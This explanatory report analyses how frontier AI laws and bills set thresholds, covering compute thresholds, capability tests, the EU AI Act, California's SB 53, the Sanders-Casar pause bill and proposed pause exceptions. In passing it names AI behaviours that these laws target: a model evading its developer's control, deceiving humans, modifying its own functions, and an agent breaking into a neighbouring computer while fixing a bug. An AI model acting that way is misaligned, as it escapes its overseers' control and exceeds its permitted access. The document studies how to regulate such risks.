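# Verifiable specifications as regulatory thresholds for frontier AI development

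## What a verifiable specification is and what a threshold does in law

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A government that wants to regulate such models has to decide which ones its rules cover, and it usually does so with a threshold, a value at which a legal duty, ban or permission begins. A verifiable specification is a demanding way to write that threshold. It is a written statement of what an AI system must, may or must not be able to do, together with a test of whether the system meets it, in a form that someone can check without trusting the developer's word. Traffic law has long used a similar approach, with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, a calibrated device to measure speed, and a police officer who does not work for the driver.

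No comparable device exists for AI capability. Whether anyone could build a good enough substitute matters most to people who propose a pause, a temporary legal or agreed halt to making frontier models more capable. A pause needs a line between the work that stops and the work that continues, and an exit condition, the stated finding or event that ends the pause.

The question became practical within three and a half years. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which has since gathered 31,810 signatures, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted those words again in 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium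 Act*. No pause followed. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposed linking pauses to tests of what models could do, pointed out that early calls for a moratorium had no such link. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they did not call for a pause. In September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged laboratories to agree a pacing framework "independently verifiable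 by third parties", and two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* a pause that would last until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place.

### The basic terms

Researchers disagree about which AI models count as frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks, so the definition excludes a narrow program for designing toxic molecules, however dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues chose "could" because many of their proposed safeguards apply before anyone knows what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead includes general-purpose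 systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. By that measure, GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 and stopped being one long ago, though it can still do any harm it could do then. A statute would have to choose between these definitions, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that theirs was too imprecise for regulatory use.

A capability is what a system can do when someone competent sets it up and asks it to, such as writing working attack software. A propensity is what the system tends to do when it could act in several ways, such as breaking into a neighbouring computer while fixing an unrelated bug because that is the shortest route. Capabilities are easier to put in a rule because a tester can ask for the behaviour, whereas a propensity may appear only in circumstances that no tester thought to recreate. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger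 thezvi, reprints a comment on this difficulty by a Google DeepMind employee who signed the July statement: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers often use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what the rule is about, as blood alcohol does for bad driving. The usual proxy for AI is training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, running at full speed for a hundred days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵. Computing needs chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can find and count, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* recommends compute as a point of control partly for that reason. The same brief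 estimates that training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that rate, a limit set at the compute used in this year's largest training run would be a quarter of the compute used in next year's. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute only as an initial way of finding the models that matter, since better data and better algorithms can also bring a model to the state of the art.

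The alternative to a proxy is an evaluation, a test that measures the ability more directly. Testers might give the model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. The count depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that finds twelve flaws in a plain chat window may find sixty when testers use a harness, software that lets it run code and try each program ten times.

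A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue, with results to support each claim, that its model cannot plan a cyberattack, that filters would stop the attempt if it could, and that staff would notice within an hour if the filters failed. Someone then has to weigh the whole argument. A specification requires less judgement when a system is assessed, because its drafters have already decided what counts as passing.

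### The parts of a complete specification

The sentence "the model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen" is too vague to decide a disputed case. A similar capability comes first in Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, and they added that nobody knows quite where the line should fall. One biologist might take "help" to mean correct answers to written questions, while another might require months of successful bench work. The sentence doesn't define how much help is meaningful or who counts as a novice. It also sets no minimum amount of testing, so a developer could try its model for an afternoon and truthfully report that it failed.

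Eight parts would turn the sentence into a specification. The *property* is the ability in question, described precisely enough that two testers would look for the same thing. The *test* is the procedure that produces a result, and the *pass mark* is the result that separates compliance from breach. Any test on a limited number of people or prompts yields an estimate, so the drafters must also state how much *confidence* they require that the true value is on the right side of the pass mark. The *conditions* cover tools, attempts, time and the budget for elicitation.

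Whether a specification is verifiable also depends on the *tester*. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free of commercial and political influence and who choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. They also grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust, using four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best practice of early 2026. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. "Verifiable" is therefore a matter of degree, and a legislature that uses the word should say how much deception the check must be able to rule out.

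The *version* matters because developers often alter their models, and a finding about one file of model weights (the numbers that training produces) may not hold for its successor. Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware and so has an interest in the market for it, suggests that such equipment might one day prove that the model running on a given set of chips is the specific one that passed certain evaluations. The proof would be an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware or software about what it ran. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents this as work in progress.

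The last issue is the *duration* of the finding. Brundage and colleagues say an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every finding to state its assumptions and lapse when one of them fails. Anderljung and colleagues note that people keep inventing ways to get more out of a model after its release, so its measured ability can rise even if its weights stay the same.

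With every part filled in, the sentence about pathogens might look like this. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Part | "The model cannot meaningfully help a novice make a pathogen" |
|---|---|
| Property | The extra share of novices who complete a fixed set of laboratory tasks on a harmless virus when they have the model; a novice is an adult with no university biology and no laboratory experience |
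| Test | A randomised trial in which half the participants have the model and internet search, and half have internet search alone |
| Pass mark | An increase of less than 5 percentage points |
| Confidence | The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies below 5 points |
| Conditions | Eight weeks of laboratory time, unlimited questions, search and coding tools, a copy of the model without its training to refuse, and 500 hours of expert elicitation beforehand |
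| Tester | A body that the regulator accredits, appoints and pays |
| Version | One weights file, identified by its cryptographic fingerprint, in one named harness |
| Duration | Six months, ending early if the developer retrains the model or adds tools, or if a new elicitation method raises its score on a related written test by more than a tenth |

Filling in the parts exposes choices that the plain sentence hides. Under a limit of 5 percentage points, a model that raised the success rate from 2% to 6% would pass even though it tripled the number of people who succeed. A drafter worried about rare successes would limit the ratio instead. High confidence also requires a large trial. Suppose that a tenth of novices succeed without the model and that the model gives them no help. For a four-in-five chance that the trial reaches the right verdict, each group needs about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.645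 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² = 445 people. Nearly nine hundred beginners would have to spend two months in a laboratory to clear one version of one model for half a year. Researchers have already run a randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, so the design is feasible, but a regulator could hardly repeat it for every update.

The filled-in version is also narrower than the original, since it leaves out trained biologists, teams, and any pathogen that behaves unlike the harmless virus used as a proxy. Here the specification can meet one meaning of "verifiable" without meeting the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible, now or soon, for outsiders to check how much computing a developer used and whether it followed an agreed testing procedure, but today's methods for examining a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to another party. An inspector might confirm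 beyond reasonable doubt that the right body ran the right trial on the right model and found an increase of one point. Concluding from this that the model will not help any novice make something lethal still requires expert judgement about how well the trial represents the world.

### Trigger, ceiling and exception

How much that gap matters depends on what the law does with the result. A trigger is a threshold that switches on duties such as reporting or testing. In one scheme the UN board describes, developers would notify their government before training a highly capable model, and companies renting out computing power would check for the notification before granting access. A crude proxy is good enough for a trigger. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, the authorities learn of the model later than they should, but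 other rules still apply.

A ceiling is a threshold that no developer may cross. The 2023 letter in effect proposed one at GPT-4, but gave no test for "more powerful". Errors do more harm at a ceiling than at a trigger, because a ceiling set too low forbids useful work and one set too high allows what the law is meant to prevent. One advantage for the regulator is that a single convincing demonstration under the stated conditions is enough to show that a model has crossed the ceiling.

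An exception lets a defined system or activity proceed during a pause, and an exit condition ends the pause for everyone. Some exit conditions involve no measurement of AI. The 2023 letter set a length of time, and Sanders's 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards. Permission to proceed can instead depend on proof of safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has asked developers to demonstrate that their approach is safe before they train and deploy a system. His colleague Stuart Russell, quoted alongside him in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, added that developers who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." A specification that worked as an exception would be one way to define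 such a demonstration.

An exception to a prohibition would need a far better measurement than a trigger does. The developer has to show that the model lacks an ability, and failure to find it is weak evidence, since a more skilful tester might have succeeded. A mistaken exception also does more damage than a ceiling that misses a dangerous model. It lifts a prohibition that was working and gives customers, insurers and other governments an official finding of safety to rely on.

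An example with assumed numbers illustrates how accurate a test must be to justify an exception. Suppose that permitting a dangerous system does a thousand times as much harm as permitting a harmless one does good. Permission then makes sense only if the chance that a system which passed is dangerous is below about one in a thousand. Suppose also that one candidate in ten is dangerous, and that the test clears every harmless system but misses a fraction *m* of the dangerous ones. The chance that a system which passed is dangerous is then 0.1*m* ÷ (0.1*m* + 0.9), which is below one in a thousand only when *m* is under 0.9%. It would be reckless to grant exceptions based on a test that missed a fifth of dangerous models, though such a test could still serve as a trigger.

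Demanding that much accuracy could make the test impossible to pass, which would turn a temporary pause into a permanent one. One OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* promised, in a comment thezvi also reprints, to fight any slide into "endless unachievable gates to proceed". Relaxing the test is risky too, because an exception is the only way to proceed during a pause, so every developer has reason to keep trying for one. If a test wrongly clears one dangerous model in a hundred, and a developer submits fifty variants of such a model whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A specification that serves as an exception must therefore both limit how often a developer may resubmit and treat near-copies of a failed model as the same model.

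## What existing laws and bills measure

The frontier AI laws enacted by Europe and several American states mostly identify the models they govern by the amount of computing used in training, then leave developers or regulators to find out what those models can do. None of these laws contains anything as detailed as the filled-in specification for pathogens. Several American proposals would go further and restrict systems because of their abilities or the harm they might cause, but their drafters have struggled to define abilities in terms a tester could apply.

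### Laws already enacted

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is classified this way mainly for having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, so a model could stop meeting it simply because rivals had improved. It also provides no way to compare two models, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer counts the FLOP itself and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. It may then argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

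The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the size and quality of the training data, the computing, cost or energy that training took, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also has to consider how many people and businesses use the model, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. Only one criterion directly concerns ability. It covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use, but the annex names no benchmark and sets no score.

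The Commission can fill that gap without a new law. Article 51 empowers it to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects, normally within three months. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Exceeding 10²⁵ only triggers these duties, and a developer that performs them may train a model of any size.

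California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward the total. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company writes its own capability thresholds, but the statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change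 them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report to the federal government on models above that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a rare attempt to fit the number to a particular danger. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to perform 10²⁶ in about twelve days. The Secretary of Commerce could revise all these figures without congressional approval.

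### Why legislators count computing

A developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before training starts, so it can report the expected number of operations in advance. Nobody can test the model's abilities until the model exists. This difference is important for a pause, which has to stop a training run before it produces the model.

A compute threshold has other advantages for lawmakers. Training operations are counted the same way for every model, and a developer cannot lower the count by training the model to do badly on a test. A statute that named a benchmark score would need amending whenever models reached full marks or the questions leaked into training data. A high compute threshold also exempts small firms, because reaching it is expensive. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations costs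 about $140 million, and training with 10²⁵ costs about $14 million.

Some bills also set a threshold in dollars. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill on developers' liability, covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. At the rental price just assumed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, so a developer would reach the cost threshold first. If the price halved, the same money would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the developer would reach the operations threshold first. A dollar threshold therefore allows more computation as chips become cheaper, unless the statute also limits operations.

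The objection to all such figures is that they measure what went into a model rather than what it can do. A huge training run on poor data can produce a mediocre model, and a small run on biological sequences might produce a dangerous one. More computing tends to produce more ability when training methods stay the same, but developers constantly improve them. The resulting errors matter most for a ceiling or a pause, since a model that falls below the threshold may escape the restriction altogether.

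### How a fixed number drifts

Suppose better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. The requirement falls to 10²⁴ FLOP when 3ᵗ = 10, which gives *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

The assumed threefold yearly gain is realistic. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Their range was five to fourteen months, so a tenfold fall would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023. With a threefold gain each year, the ability they had in mind would now take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and a developer could rent the chips for roughly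 half a million dollars. An outsider might need more, since leading companies keep some of their methods secret and some improvements help only very large runs.

Meanwhile, the compute used to train the largest model doubles every six months, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief. At that rate, it rises 64-fold in three years. A fixed compute threshold set at the 2023 frontier would now cover many models that are far behind the frontier, and would miss smaller models with abilities that once required a frontier training run. Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on the law's purpose. The EU's definition concerns models that match the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise it. A law meant to prevent any model from having a particular dangerous ability would have to lower it by two-thirds every year.

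Lowering the threshold at that pace would take it from 10²⁵ operations to about 4 × 10²² in five years. A cluster of 128 of the chips described above could perform that many in nine days, which a university department can afford. The regulator would go from watching a handful of companies to watching thousands of laboratories, many of them doing nothing dangerous.

Other developments are harder to offset by adjusting the threshold, because they affect some models much more than others. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes about two. A student model with 30 billion parameters that learns from 5 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²³ operations. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes all of those tokens,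 that adds about 5 × 10²⁴. The recitals of the EU Act indicate that generating synthetic data counts towards the total, but the total here is about 5.9 × 10²⁴, which is below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly, by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

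Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that many such improvements, including tools, better prompting and fine-tuning, raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so it would barely change the total under California's rule, which counts later training. A new harness would add nothing to the total because it involves no training.

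Training-compute thresholds also exclude the computation done when someone uses the model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a thousand-token answer. Making a hundred attempts at a problem, each with a million tokens of reasoning, takes 2 × 10¹⁹. The extra computation may well solve problems that the short answer could not, so two customers with different budgets can get quite different abilities from the same weights.

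### Bills that would test models or weigh harm

Federal testing before release is currently voluntary. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a process for developers to share models with the government first, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make federal testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Congress Docket's section-by-section summary. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that publishing an open-source model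 would count as deployment.

The department would run standardised and classified tests, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, and would report the risks to the developer. The bill requires developers to take part but sets no pass mark, so a model with alarming results could still go on sale. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days. According to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, the plan must cover behaviour such as self-replication and potential use as a weapon. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Gathering evidence first is a reasonable choice for legislators who do not yet know what to prohibit.

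The timing of the tests is a weakness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which praises the bill overall but objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. A company could therefore run a very capable system on its own premises for months without telling the department. The number would also be hard to update. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs both chambers and the president's signature, much like an ordinary statute. If efficiency tripled each year, a two-year delay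 would leave the number nine times too high for the ability it was meant to catch.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has pitched lawmakers a draft bill whose threshold is the harm a model could cause, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess companies and models. The companies could pay the evaluators, but the fee could not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found one of these imminent risks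 would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could do so.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but there they are used to determine what a company must plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they would help determine whether a model stays on the market. The draft gives exact figures for the size of the harm but describes its probability only as "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose evaluators estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people this year. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the number in the draft, yet a judge might reasonably decide that such an event is not imminent. Another judge might suspend a model that was quite likely to contribute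 to 60 injuries. A drafter could reduce the disagreement by specifying a probability and a time period, but evaluators would then have to estimate the odds of events that have never happened.

The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House in the summer of 2026.

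Other proposals rely more on official judgement. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government deems too dangerous (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Officials could respond quickly to dangers that the bill's drafters had not foreseen, but developers could not know the limit in advance. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal standards body track how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. Such measurements could one day help regulators set a threshold.

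### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of these bills that combines a pause with a permanent ban. Senator Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Casar introduced H.R. 10538 a day later. The pause depends on training compute. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a number that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which went on sale in early 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice that threshold.

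During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Read literally, the ban on modification would stop a developer from retraining a model to repair a dangerous flaw. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Neither condition depends on measuring AI, and a president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. Under the bill's definition of a covered system, work below 10²⁵ operations could continue, even if it was dangerous, unless the bill banned it separately.

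An earlier bill by Sanders would impose a pause by restricting data centres. LegisLetter's *S. 4214* reports that the moratorium would cover sites used for AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use advanced cooling. Inspectors could check those features without examining any code. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, a 20-megawatt site holds about 14,000 chips and can perform 10²⁵ operations in three weeks. But the moratorium would leave existing data centres running, and many are far larger than 20 megawatts.

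Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the new department before starting to develop a system and get its final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and that some people who broke the law recklessly could face up to 20 years in prison.

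The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

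The list is more concrete than the word "superintelligence", but each item still needs a test. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive humans, so a literal reading would cover almost every model in use. If the drafters mean a tendency to deceive people in earnest, they are regulating a propensity, which is harder to test for than a capacity. "Modify its own functions" could describe a system that retrains its own weights, or one that only edits a file of instructions it reads later.

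### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors have defined superintelligence in two different ways. An undated summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that could easily be modified to do so. The press release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains" and omits the clause on modification. Neither document is the text of the bill, which may contain that clause. The Standard's paraphrase of the House bill, which refers to AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, is closer to the press release.

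If the statute follows the press release, its definition of superintelligence will exclude systems that equal people without surpassing them, which is roughly what artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the legislation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording would probably ban Astra permanently. Under the press release's wording, OpenAI could argue that Astra was not superintelligent, although the pause and the list of precursors might still apply.

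Requiring "most domains" instead of "a broad range" would also exclude uneven systems. If a regulator divided intellectual work into a hundred domains, a system might beat people in 40, equal them in 30 and do worse in 30. It would match or exceed human performance in 70 domains, which is a broad range by any ordinary reading, but exceed it in only 40, which is not most. Without the clause on modification, a developer could also keep an unmodified model that would cross the threshold after a week of fine-tuning.

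Neither wording specifies which humans set the standard, and that omission may matter more than the choice of verb. Models already on sale probably outperform an average adult in tax law, organic chemistry and many other subjects. If the standard is the best specialist in each field, a system could transform the economy and remain legal. A second part of the definition covers AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Testers cannot ask for a demonstration of that, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities and would need separate thresholds for those.

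A loose definition does less harm in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, where it mainly guides what the Energy Department studies, than in the Sanders-Casar bill, where similar wording would determine whether a product is lawful or criminal. According to LegisLetter, the Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence also includes "match or exceed", along with long-term autonomy and potential self-modification.

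### After the November elections

None of the federal bills has become law. The Sanders-Casar bills are in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to The Standard. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the pause and the ban on their agenda from the first day. Her party will have to reintroduce the bills, because any that the present Congress leaves unpassed lapse on 3 January 2027. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump, who will still have his veto, has resisted calls for greater oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Reintroduction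 would at least let the drafters add the missing tests.

The table compares the main texts as they stand in December 2026.

| Law or proposal | What it measures | Who measures, and when | Who may change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or the Annex XIII criteria | The developer, which gives notice within two weeks; the Commission may designate others | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | In force |
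| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | The developer, during training and later modification | The state legislature, with yearly official advice | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same figures as California | The developer | The state legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data; large computing clusters | Developers and cluster owners, in reports to the government | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
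| Hawley-Blumenthal, S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations, followed by tests with no pass mark | The developer counts; the Energy Department tests | The Energy Secretary proposes and Congress approves | Not passed; lapses on 3 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damages | Registered evaluators, periodically; a judge decides on suspension | Congress, by amending the law | A draft shown to lawmakers |
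| Sanders-Casar, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | At least 10²⁵ operations for the pause, as reported; abilities for the bans | The new department, from the development plan to deployment | The head of the new department, every year | In committee; lapses on 3 January 2027 |

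## Proposed exceptions to a pause

The Sanders-Casar pause would stop all covered systems at once and release them all together. Researchers, campaigners and one company's chief executive have published designs that would allow some work before the pause ends. Some exempt systems that are small or have an approved purpose, and others exempt systems whose developers have offered evidence of safety. A pause can also end for everyone when a stated condition is met, or be replaced by rules that allow progress at a limited speed. The designs differ greatly in how much an inspector could check.

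### Exemptions by size and purpose

MIRI, the nonprofit that objected to the timing of tests in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developer could keep running it but could not train another model with that much compute.

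Suppose a company wants to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP. Its government first gives the draft treaty's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must agree in writing, so either country can refuse. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a halt if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft doesn't define "worrisome", so the company has no score to aim for.

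A separate clause allows exceptions based on purpose. The technical body may authorise them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. An exception could permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a run below it. The clause does not limit an exempt system's capabilities, so "medical technology" could mean a program that reads X-rays, or an AI hospital assistant with comprehensive medical knowledge that can also reason and write code.

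Limits on hardware back up the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the largest legal unmonitored cluster would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research, to stop better training methods from eroding these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The approved list of methods would keep the next such invention out of permitted training runs. They acknowledge that banning part of a scientific field, as the draft does, is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

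*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation behind a model's output. It also caps a system's running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100s at full capacity, so few narrow systems would come close to either limit.

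Below those ceilings, Aguirre relies first on liability. The developer of a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. A developer could face ordinary liability instead by presenting a safety case that its system lacks one of the three properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but not general.

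A mistaken exemption does less harm under Aguirre's scheme than under the treaty, because the system stays below the ceilings and its developer is still liable for negligence. But a court would need a test for each property. One of Aguirre's exempt categories is the "passive" system, which is largely incapable of independent action. Passivity is especially easy to remove, because a programmer can make a chatbot act by itself by putting it in a loop that feeds its answers back to it as instructions.

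### Permission in return for proof

A model's size and purpose don't establish that it is safe, which is a reason to require evidence about the model itself. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025) sets out a plan written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Training below a "danger threshold", for which the plan gives no number, would be unregulated. Training above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal everywhere except in one international laboratory. Between the two, a developer would have to give a certified regulator "affirmative evidence" that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low.

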